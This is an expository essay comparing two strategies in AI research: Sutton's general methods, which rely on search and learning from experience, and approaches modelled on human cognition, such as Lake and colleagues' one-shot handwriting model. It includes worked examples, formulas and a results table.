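# Should AI research seek general principles of intelligence or imitate the human mind?

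## What the two strategies are

Artificial intelligence is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people and animals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how to build such machines. Some look for general principles, or methods that would work on almost any problem, and leave the machine to find out the rest. Others borrow what they can from the human mind, because it is the most capable intelligence anyone knows.

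Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, argued for general principles at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. The reporter 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, quoted him as telling researchers to look for the basic principles of intelligence and not to let the particular details of their own minds mislead them. He said they should let the machine discover regularities for itself instead of building in the ones people have already discovered. His "particular details" included even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics, which he regards as contents of the one world people happen to live in. Sutton had made the same argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), where he asked for machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

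There are at least three things a designer might choose not to imitate, and people who agree about one often disagree about another. A program that plays checkers (draughts) illustrates the differences well, and most of the vocabulary comes from that example.

### A program that plays checkers

A program that has only the rules of a game can still play by search, which means trying out many possible actions by computation and comparing the results. McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, described the usual procedure. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, down to some fixed depth. It gives a numerical value to the position at the end of each line and works backwards. A position takes the value of its best continuation if it is the program's turn, and of its worst if it is the opponent's, because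 a sensible opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. The program then plays the move with the highest value.

The possible lines of play multiply quickly, so shortcuts matter. McCarthy noticed one in 1956. Suppose the program has found a move that wins a piece, then considers a second move and finds a reply that leaves the two sides level. It can drop the second move without checking the remaining replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first. Programmers call the general form of this shortcut alpha-beta.

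Most lines of play that a program searches stop long before the game is over, so it needs a way to score the positions where they stop. A designer can write a formula that gives some points for each man and more for a king, or the program can learn to improve its scoring from data. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, an early and famous example of learning, went through published games and adjusted the weights in its formula so that it proposed the moves experts thought good as often as possible.

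Reinforcement learning does without the experts. It is learning by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. The designer gives the program 1 for a win and 0 for anything else and lets it play against copies of itself, which researchers call self-play. As it plays, the program builds up a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. In this case the estimate is just the chance of winning. One common rule corrects the estimate for each position by looking at the next:

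new V(s) = V(s) + η × [V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the present position, V(s′) the estimate for the one that follows, and η a small step size. If the program thought its chance was 0.6 and a moment later thinks it is 0.8, a step size of 0.1 raises the old estimate to 0.62. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of V(s′), and over many games the results work their way back to the early positions. Sutton's word for the raw material here is experience: the stream of an agent's own observations, actions and rewards, as opposed to data that people have made. (An agent is any system that perceives and acts.)

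Even this program starts with some built-in structure, because its designer chose how to encode the board and what kind of formula it could learn. Built-in structure, also called inductive bias or a prior, is any assumption that the designer fixes before learning starts. It can help a program learn faster, but it can also prevent the program from learning some things. McCarthy gives the example of a trick that beat Samuel's program. A well-placed black king can immobilize two white men. If it holds them there while the other men on both sides become kings, black outnumbers white on the rest of the board and wins. The loss was too many moves ahead for the program's search to find. The program also couldn't learn the trick or be told about it, because no setting of its weights could represent it. A programmer could add the knowledge by rewriting the code, which McCarthy compared to "educating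 humans through brain surgery".

Pretraining, a newer term, is the first stage of training for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge amount of mostly human text. The equivalent in checkers would be learning to guess the next move from millions of recorded human games before playing a single game. Reinforcement learning can come afterwards.

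Search and learning are the main examples of what this debate calls general methods, which assume little about any one subject and improve with more computation. An older vocabulary distinguishes weak methods, which use only general principles, from strong methods, which draw on human knowledge of a subject. "Weak" describes how little a method assumes, not how well it performs. A puzzle from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) illustrates the difference, though he used it to make another point. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A weak method tries 51, then 52, and so on, and reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt. A strong method uses the fact that the answer must be a perfect square, which leaves only seven candidates, and reaches 81 on the second attempt. This knowledge saves twenty-nine attempts,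 but it doesn't help with puzzles unrelated to squares, and on a fast computer the saving would be too small to notice.

### Three things that imitation can mean

Copying human cognition means designing a system to work as researchers think the mind or brain works. In a board game, the system would make plans and consider only moves that further a plan or refute one. McCarthy pointed out that the chess programs of 1971 did not work this way. A program might examine the same pointless pawn move fifty times while deciding how to open the game, whereas a human player sees once that the move has no special merit and then ignores it.

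A designer can also build human knowledge into a system by writing in facts, rules or hand-designed features about a subject. MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, diagnosed bacterial blood infections using knowledge its engineers had obtained from experts. McCarthy wrote that, within its limits, it did better than medical students or practising doctors. Yet it had no representation of patients, doctors, hospitals or death. The experts knew about all of these, so the engineers must have forced what the experts told them into a framework of their own. MYCIN therefore contained some of what doctors know but did not model how they think.

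To train a system on human output, the designer collects what people have written or done and teaches the system to predict or reproduce it. This requires neither a theory of the mind nor a list of facts. Samuel trained his checkers program this way on book games, and developers pretrain language models this way on text.

McCarthy saw no need to imitate human methods, but he accepted another kind of imitation, which was building in human knowledge. He held that AI researchers were free to use methods nobody observes in people, and he doubted that anyone seriously wanted to imitate all the peculiarities of the human mind. But he spent much of his career trying to express a large body of common-sense facts about the world as logical formulas that a machine could use. Sutton likes McCarthy's definition of intelligence but rejects that programme. *The Bitter Lesson* includes space and objects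 among the things that designers should leave out.

Training on human output is harder to assign to either strategy. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models a way of using massive computation, as a general method should, and "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel thought human text could be the starting point for that kind of learning. Neither proposed copying human cognition. Sutton was the one who appealed to nature, since he thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He objects to using what is special about people as the guide, but not to learning from animals.

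Attempts to measure the human contribution to an AI system face the same difficulty, because the result depends on whether one counts the designer's effort or the origin of the data. *A 3D Characterization Framework for Intelligent Sequential Decision Making* (Gojayev and Fortuna, 2026) grades the contribution as high, medium or low at each stage of a system's design, training and use. For knowledge supplied during training, it grades pretraining on unlabelled text as low, because the model extracts its own training signal and people specify very little. It grades reinforcement learning on expert-designed tasks as high. Sutton would presumably grade the text-trained model as high too, since people wrote the text. Much of the current argument over language models depends on which of the two one counts.

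### How the founders saw the choice

Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and he guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty workers might finish in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. To reduce this labour, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so fairly easy to program. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that will correct it.

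Sutton quotes Turing as an ally, and Turing partly agrees with him. Turing described a machine in which a reward makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur and a punishment makes them less likely, which is reinforcement learning in outline. He had built one and taught it a few things. But he thought that rewards and punishments could "at best be a part of the teaching process", because a pupil taught only this way can take in no more information than their number allows. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing at the words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. Turing thought the teacher needed a language as well. He left open whether the child machine should start out as simple as possible or with a complete system of logical inference "built in". He still hoped that its education would produce an imitation of a human adult.

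Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon (1958) instead proposed that a program could serve as a theory of human problem solving. It would predict which of a series of mathematical problems a person would solve and, up to a constant, how long each would take. By this standard, a program that always succeeds where people fail is a bad theory, however useful it may be. Seeking general principles is still compatible with imitating people. They attempted both in their best-known program, the General Problem Solver, because they assumed that human thinking relies on a few methods that apply to many subjects.

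McCarthy thought the main business of AI was to study problem solving independently of how animals or humans do it. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* argued that a critical 1973 survey of the field by the British physicist James Lighthill had left no room for this work. Lighthill had allowed for practical applications, studies of the nervous system, and robots as a bridge between them. McCarthy replied that chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". In 1971 he had similarly claimed that good play needs alpha-beta or something equivalent, "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian". If he was right, a researcher can find such methods by studying either the game or the player. In 2007 he still described two lines of research, a biological one that imitates human psychology or physiology and a "phenomenal" one that formalises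 common-sense facts and the problems the world presents. He saw them as competing in a race in which both seemed to be moving slowly, and he expected both to succeed eventually.

Marvin Minsky of MIT divided the field three ways in *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection he edited in the 1960s. According to a 1970 review in the *Review of Metaphysics*, the three avenues were the discovery of self-organizing systems, working models of human behaviour that incorporate psychological theories, and "heuristic" machines with no bias towards human characteristics. The first is the closest to Sutton's approach, because a self-organizing system starts from simple parts and principles and acquires its abilities by adapting. Minsky described the aim of the heuristic avenue as machine intelligence "without any prejudice toward making the system simple, biological, or humanoid", in a passage quoted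 in a book by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and reprinted in The New York Review of Books. He was declining both to imitate people and to insist on a few clean principles. He thought researchers might first have to build something intelligent out of ad hoc mechanisms, and only then learn how to design it more simply.

### What would make a strategy right

People who argue about these strategies often apply different tests. The obvious test is current performance, but Sutton's claim is mainly about whether progress lasts. He accepts that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but says that the gains later level off and that this approach can even hold back further progress. Comparing the strategies in any single year therefore cannot settle his claim.

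McCarthy cared more about scientific understanding. If a computer needed vast amounts of computation to match a person, he took it as evidence that its designers did not understand the mechanisms the task requires. He complained that competition had taken over computer chess, as if geneticists had spent the years after 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. Sutton presents Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as a leading success, but by McCarthy's standard it is a sign of ignorance.

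Either strategy can take more resources, since general methods tend to replace expert labour with computation. Turing's child machine was a way to avoid three thousand years of programming. But when Gojayev and Fortuna tested several systems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, those built on language models used far more memory and time than a specialised planner or a reinforcement learner. The test covered one puzzle and some fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about the resources either strategy needs in general.

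Another consideration is safety, which includes whether people can predict what a machine will do and correct it when it goes wrong. Turing described part of this problem in 1950. He wrote that someone programming an ordinary calculation wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" and can predict its behaviour only to some extent.

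## The case for general principles and agents that learn for themselves

Most people know the case for general principles from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that makes two separate claims, one about the history of AI research and the price of computation, and the other about what minds contain.

### The two claims of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton sets out the historical claim as four observations about seventy years of research:

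1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as if they will always have the computer they have now, and in that case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But in a 2026 interview, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton used the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months. At that rate it grows fourfold over a three-year project, which some well-chosen human knowledge might match, but about a hundredfold over ten years.

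Cheap computation explains why a general method catches up, but not why built-in knowledge should do any harm, since a designer could start with what people know and add search and learning afterwards. Sutton agrees that this is possible in principle, but he expects a conflict for practical reasons. Time spent on one approach is not available for the other, researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make general methods harder to apply. Only the last reason is about the technology itself. When Patel pressed him on why people get locked in, Sutton said that he was speculating. The third observation therefore depends heavily on the essay's historical cases: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

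The lesson also allows for sophisticated algorithms. Sutton told Sequoia that researchers need "fancy algorithms", as long as these improve with computation.

The essay's other claim is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Sutton's examples are space, objects, symmetries and other agents, all of which he regards as parts of an endlessly complex outside world. He argues that designers should build in only the methods that can find good approximations to this complexity, and leave the finding to those methods. He adds that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

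Either claim could be true without the other. A fact can be easy to write down and still not be worth the effort. The fact that helped with the number puzzle in the previous section was very simple, but on a fast computer it was hardly worth having. Conversely, suppose minds are as complicated as Sutton thinks but computation stops getting cheaper. A rough hand-written version of a mind might then outperform anything a learning system could achieve on affordable hardware, even though nobody could write down everything a mind contains.

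Different evidence also bears on each claim. A compact, accurate theory of how people represent objects would count against the claim about complexity, even if it never improved a chess program. If a series of hand-built systems kept their lead as computers got faster, that would count against the historical claim, however complicated minds turned out to be.

### What Sutton takes from animals

Sutton told Sequoia that animal learning inspires his work but does not constrain it. He is looking for mechanisms that all animals share, including learning to predict what will happen and learning what to do by trial and error. His usual example is the squirrel because it has both mechanisms, and it reliably gets into the bird feeder without language or school.

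He also thinks that animals never learn from examples of correct behaviour, as a language model does in pretraining. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". The child hears the sound and has to discover by trial how to produce it. Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, added that the teacher's muscle movements would be the wrong answer anyway, because the child has a different mouth.

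Patel objected that this leaves out what people can do and squirrels cannot. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, make the bait and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". But if the aim is a machine that can do science, the abilities that people have and squirrels lack may be most of what matters.

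Animals are also born with some knowledge of the world's contents. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, gives the example of a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. The paper answers that an agent can hold only so much prior knowledge, and that useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. This is a reason to expect designers to build in prior knowledge badly, but it does not show that an agent is better off with none.

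### Temporal-difference learning

The mechanism at the centre of Sutton's work is temporal-difference learning, a way to learn predictions from later predictions. The previous section gave its simplest form, for a game in which nothing counts until the end. The general form allows for rewards along the way:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) and V(s′) are again the estimates before and after a step, and r is any reward that arrives in between. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 discounted over seventeen steps is worth about 0.84. The result δ, called the temporal-difference error, is how much better or worse the step turned out than the agent had predicted. The agent then moves V(s) by a fraction of δ.

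Sutton explained the idea to Patel with a capture in chess. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, takes a piece, and now estimates it at 0.7. The game isn't over, so r = 0, and γ = 1 because a win is worth the same however long it takes. Then δ = 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.5 to 0.52. The program can use the same error to make the capturing move more likely next time. If the capture was a mistake, the program's estimates will fall later in the game, and over many games those negative errors will lower the estimates for earlier positions, back to the one right after the capture.

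So the program learns from an event in the middle of the game, even though the only reward comes at the end. Sutton thinks the same process could handle much longer tasks. Someone who starts a company may wait ten years for the payoff, but each sign of progress raises their estimate of success, which reinforces the steps that led to that progress.

Turing had objected that a pupil can take in only as much information as its rewards and punishments carry. Patel raised a similar worry about a new employee, who has to learn a client's preferences and a company's habits mostly without reward. Sutton replied that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from. His standard agent has a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that summarises the agent's situation, and a transition model that predicts what will follow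 from an action. The agent can check that prediction against everything it then observes, so it can learn plenty even on a day without reward. This answers Turing's objection for knowledge of the world, though the agent still needs reward to learn which outcomes are good.

### The OaK architecture

A transition model that predicts only the next fraction of a second is of little use for planning a journey. OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's proposal for an agent that works out larger units of thought for itself. It is the eleventh of twelve steps in the research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski set out in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022). Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a cycle with five stages: features, subproblems, options, a transition model and planning.

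The cycle is easier to follow in a small test world, such as the one in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022), a grid with two rooms connected by a doorway. The agent starts in one room, moves one square at a time, and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal in the other. Between the start and the doorway is an area where each step gives a reward of −1, so the best route goes around it.

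The agent begins by constructing features. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of the agent's situation. For example, a feature might be 1 when the agent is in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. The agent builds new features out of old ones and ranks them by how useful they have been.

For each highly ranked feature, the agent sets itself a subproblem, which is to reach a situation where that feature is high. Many earlier methods ignored the ordinary rewards at this stage. An agent that did so here would take the shortest path to the doorway and walk straight through the costly area. Sutton and colleagues keep the ordinary rewards in force and add a bonus for stopping in the right place:

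bonus = (w̄ − w) × x

In this formula, x is the value of the feature where the agent stops, w is the feature's current weight in the agent's estimate of future reward, and w̄ is one of the highest weights the feature has had. The researchers set w̄ to 1 for the doorway. If the agent has not yet learned that the doorway is worth anything, w = 0 and the bonus for stopping there is 1. The bonus makes the agent practise reaching places that are sometimes valuable, so it already has the skill when it needs to reach them.

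The solution to a subproblem is an option, which consists of a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. Here, the agent goes around the area that reduces its reward and stops at the doorway. It can learn this option with a version of the temporal-difference rule.

It then learns a transition model of the option, which predicts where the agent will be when the option ends and how much reward it will have collected by then. This model is the "knowledge" in the architecture's name. In the World AI Conference speech that 胡 reported, Sutton complained that the industry treats world models as low-level physics simulators. He gave the example of using a transition model to predict whether he would be happy if he took a certain job.

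In the last stage, planning, the agent uses the model to predict the outcome of taking an option, then corrects its value estimates and policy accordingly. Because the whole walk to the doorway counts as one step, the agent can plan further ahead with the same amount of computation.

The cycle then repeats. The agent tracks which features, options and models have helped it and replaces those that have not. It builds more abstract features from the useful ones. The designer supplies this process but none of the subproblems. In a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026, Sutton compared the process to a baby in a video moving from toy to toy and trying to make one of them repeat a sound (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

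In the two-room world, planning with the option that respected rewards was much faster than planning with single moves, but planning with the shortest path to the doorway was slower than using no option. The choice of subproblem therefore matters a lot, at least in this example. But the researchers chose the doorway themselves and gave the planner accurate models, so the comparison does not test whether an agent can find good features and learn good models on its own.

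Sutton said at MIT that he has no large-scale demonstration of OaK. The main reason he gave is that every part of the architecture must keep learning for as long as the agent runs, and today's neural networks do this badly. New learning can overwrite what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, or the network can gradually lose its ability to learn. He proposes giving each weight in the network its own step size, which the system also learns, so that a new example changes only the weights it should. He also proposes continually adding units with random weights, because a network eventually uses up the random variety it starts with. Even so, he told the audience that the core of a general agent might one day fit into about five pages of code, though for now this is only a hope about what researchers will find.

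### Why an agent would have to keep learning

This effort would be unnecessary if developers could teach a system everything before releasing it. Sutton argues that they cannot because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. He considers this obvious because the world contains other agents. Two minds of equal size cannot each hold a complete model of the other, let alone of everything else. An agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

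Suppose an agent has to predict the daily temperature in a place where it is 25 degrees all summer and 5 degrees all winter, but can remember only one number. Its best permanent guess is 15, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. An agent with the same memory that keeps correcting its guess will soon be close to 25 in summer and close to 5 in winter. A larger agent that could store a calendar would not need to keep correcting itself. The argument for continual learning, or learning that goes on during use, is that no agent in the real world is large enough to store everything it needs. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting design problem as how a small agent can take in, keep and discard the right information.

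Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised the hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. Reinforcement learning usually treats the agent and its environment as separate, so a designer could in principle make the agent larger than its world. In this paper, the agent is a program running inside an environment that is itself an unlimited computation, so the environment is always larger than the agent. They score the agent by its "interactivity", roughly its ability to keep producing new behaviour that it can still learn to predict. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

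That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the experiments measure interactivity as the improvement in prediction over an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that stops can hardly score well on that measure. The result does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping a kitchen clean, would always do worse if it stopped learning. The experiments also confirmed that current methods are far from what Sutton needs. Deep nonlinear networks, which modern AI relies on, had trouble sustaining their interactivity, while deep linear networks, which are much simpler, sustained more of it as they grew.

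Simulation is one possible way around the problem, because it can produce as much data as anyone wants. Sutton's interviewer at Sequoia pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and adjust to real roads afterwards. Javed replied that engineers have to build the simulator, notice where it differs from the road and fix it. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. He thereby concedes that simulation works when enough engineers work on it, but challenges the idea that they could do this for every task people might want a machine to perform.

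### Is reward enough?

An agent that learns for itself needs a goal, and Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising reward is enough. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be seen as a means by which an agent gets as much reward as possible from its environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, and might even need language to persuade the children to make less mess.

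"Reward Is Enough" argues that many different simple rewards would lead to much the same abilities, because an agent needs those abilities in a rich environment whatever its goal. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that a designer can invent a reward for any behaviour, such as rewarding a program for correct sentences so that it learns to produce them. The paper also conjectures that trial and error is the most general way to acquire these abilities. As evidence, it cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that was rewarded only for the final result but developed openings, tactics and a sense of territory without separate training in each.

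The main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), disputes the assumption that reward can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and had treated methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* defends keeping them separate. If the kitchen robot's reward is the sum of a score for cleanliness and a score for the children's safety, the robot can make up for putting the children in slight danger by getting the kitchen very clean. A designer can change the weights, but has to get them right before knowing all the situations in which they will apply. This is a serious objection to using one number as the goal of a machine that people have to live with, but a weaker objection to the idea that pursuing a single reward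 can produce intelligent behaviour.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls that hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its supporters mostly point out that known solutions are consistent with it. Almost any ability can be explained this way, since one can imagine a reward that the ability would help to obtain. AlphaZero is better evidence than the squirrel, because the researchers fixed the reward first and saw the abilities afterwards. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and the hypothesis is about worlds that have neither.

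### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned these ideas into a programme for the whole field. They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably cannot take it beyond human ability in the most important ones. High-quality human data is running out, and it does not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. A system that learns only from human thought also inherits human mistakes. A system trained on the best thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed to interact with the world to find out that this was wrong.

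They propose that agents should have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and use sensors, software and machines as well as text. The agents should plan with models of what their actions will cause, and need not reason in human language. Their rewards should come from the consequences of their actions. If an expert scores a cake recipe after only reading it, the reward reflects the expert's prejudgement, and the agent can never discover a recipe better than the expert can recognise. If somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is "grounded" in the result, even though it still comes from a person.

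Users would still set the goals. Someone might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was unhappy with the outcome, their feedback would adjust the network. The agent would learn mostly from measurements, with a little human guidance about which ones matter.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, so it learned from far more experience than human data. But a proof checker quickly determines exactly whether each attempt is correct, and a fitness coach will never get that kind of feedback from a user's heart rate. Silver and Sutton write that earlier reinforcement learners did not move from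 closed simulations to open-ended reality. They expect agents that can use computers, together with newer learning methods, to do so.

They are also more flexible about continual learning than Sutton has sometimes been on his own. In a footnote, they allow an agent to adapt by any means, including by using feedback in its context, the text a language model is currently processing. In 2026 Sutton dismissed this kind of adaptation when Sequoia raised it, arguing that the weights of such models never change. If the footnote is right, an assistant that keeps good notes already does part of what the big world hypothesis requires.

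The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that the programme leaves out learning from other people through language, which is one of the main ways people learn. A child who hears that the stove is hot doesn't have to touch it. Silver and Sutton partly answer this by saying that experience and human data are not exact opposites, and that a dog's experience includes its dealings with people. By the same reasoning, a warning about the stove is part of the child's experience. But this doesn't explain how an agent that learns from consequences comes to understand a sentence well enough to act on it without testing it first, which language models are already good at.

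### How far Sutton thinks the lesson extends

Sutton is less opposed to built-in knowledge than his slogans suggest. According to The Tech, he predicted at MIT that future textbooks would tell readers to build in some good domain knowledge and then let the agent's knowledge grow independently and without limit. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he sounds one-sided only because everyone else neglects learning. These remarks make it harder to read the lesson as a ban on built-in knowledge, but he gives designers no rule for deciding how much to build in.

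Patel suggested that once AI systems can do research, the supply of expert labour will grow as fast as computation, and hand-made solutions might then be worth the trouble. Sutton doubted that such systems would need them, but he described the lesson as an observation about one period of 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70. Patel's scenario would remove the main reason for the historical claim, which is that computation becomes cheap while expertise stays expensive. Sutton would then have to rely on his other claim, that the world is too complex for anyone to write down, however many researchers try.

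## The case for modelling human cognition and the brain

One reason to study people is that they are the only known example of general intelligence. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) called the human brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". If neuroscientists discover that an ability depends on some mechanism in the brain, AI researchers have a good candidate to try in a machine.

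The best-known version of the argument comes from cognitive science. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) wrote that reverse engineering the mind would keep helping AI for as long as natural intelligence remained the best example of intelligence. They limited this claim to tasks that people are good at, and called it perfectly reasonable to build AI without studying people. In 2016 people were still better at understanding scenes, learning languages and recognising speech. Machines have since caught up on much of that list, so the argument now depends more on how little experience people need to learn than on what they can do.

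### How much experience people need

One of the main examples in the 2016 paper is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. Lake and colleagues compared a professional gamer with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games by reinforcement learning from the pixels and the score. The gamer had practised for about two hours, while DQN had played for the equivalent of 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much. Later versions came close to the human score, but after two hours one was still below 3.5 percent of it, which is hardly better than random play. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the gamer's score within twenty minutes of practice.

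A person who knows Frostbite can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

The human player has already seen ice, bears and other video games, which makes the comparison unfair. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, so anyone who wants a machine to learn as fast as a person has to work out what people start with.

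Machines have narrowed the gap with humans on Atari games. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan, beat the human score on the median game of a standard set after two hours of play. The gap in language is much larger. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a person learns a language from 10 million to 100 million words. Large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many, and models trained on a human-sized amount are much less impressive.

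### What people start with

Lake and colleagues proposed a list of ingredients that explain fast human learning. They call the two that are present in infancy "start-up software". The first is intuitive physics. By two months, babies expect objects to move along smooth paths, stay in one piece and not pass through each other. One hypothesis is that the mind runs a rough simulation, like the physics engine in a video game. This would let someone looking at a tower of blocks judge whether it will fall, and also what would happen if the blocks were glued together or somebody knocked the table. A neural network called PhysNet learned to judge whether a tower would fall about as well as people do, but it needed more than 100,000 examples and learned only that one judgement, for towers of two to four blocks.

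Babies also have an intuitive psychology, in which they assume that other people have goals and act efficiently to reach them. Suppose one character is heading for a box and another blocks the way. Most observers see the second as unhelpful. But if the box contains something dangerous that the first doesn't know about, the second is being kind. A system that relied on visual cues would need a new exception for every such case, whereas a system that represents goals and beliefs can work out each one.

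The other ingredients concern learning. People build causal models, which represent how the things they see came about. They also build new ideas from familiar parts, a property called compositionality, so someone who knows wheels and handlebars can more easily understand an odd two-wheeled vehicle the first time they see it. And they learn to learn, so experience with one task helps them learn related tasks faster.

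Sutton lists objects and other agents among the things that designers should not build in. But Lake and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether the ingredients come from genes, experience or an engineer, as long as the machine has them by the time it faces a new task. Their disagreement with Sutton is therefore partly about what a learning system must end up with and partly about whether general methods will get it there. They thought that training a fixed network from scratch might never produce such representations, however much data it had.

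### A program that learns to write

Their demonstration was a model of handwriting that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had published in 2015 in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets in a dataset called Omniglot, recording the pen strokes as well as the finished images. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), used 30 of these alphabets to learn how people write in general. The researchers then tested it on characters from alphabets it had not been trained on.

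BPL represents a character as a small program for drawing it. It can invent a new one in four steps:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has, and how many smaller movements make up each stroke, according to how common each number was in the 30 alphabets.
2. It picks the movements from a library of basic pen movements that it learned from the recordings. Each choice depends on the movement before.
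3. It sets the size and exact curve of each movement.
4. It decides where each stroke begins, which can be at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or in a place of its own.

This gives a type of character, such as the letter A in general. To draw one particular A, BPL adds some unsteadiness to the strokes, stretches or tilts the whole character a little, and turns the path of the pen into pixels. If ψ is the program for the type, θ one particular way of drawing it and I the image, the probability of all three together is:

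P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

The first factor measures how plausible ψ is as a character, the second how natural this way of drawing it is, and the third how well the ink matches the image.

To learn a character from a single image, BPL works backwards and looks for programs that make this product large. There are too many programs to try them all, so a fast method proposes some ways the pen could have traced the image, and a slower search improves the most promising ones. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL adjusts its best programs to fit the new image and calculates how probable that image is, given the first. In one of the paper's examples, the logarithm of this probability was −646 for the right image, and −1,276 and −1,794 for two wrong ones.

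In the main test, people and programs saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among twenty from the same alphabet, written by another person. Random guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time.

| Who or what took the test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, a neural network optimised for this task | 8.0% |
| BPL without learning to learn | 11.0% |
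| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% |
| BPL without compositionality (one stroke per character) | 14.0% |
| Hierarchical deep model, a probabilistic model for one-shot learning | 34.8% |
| Direct comparison of the two shapes | 38.8% |

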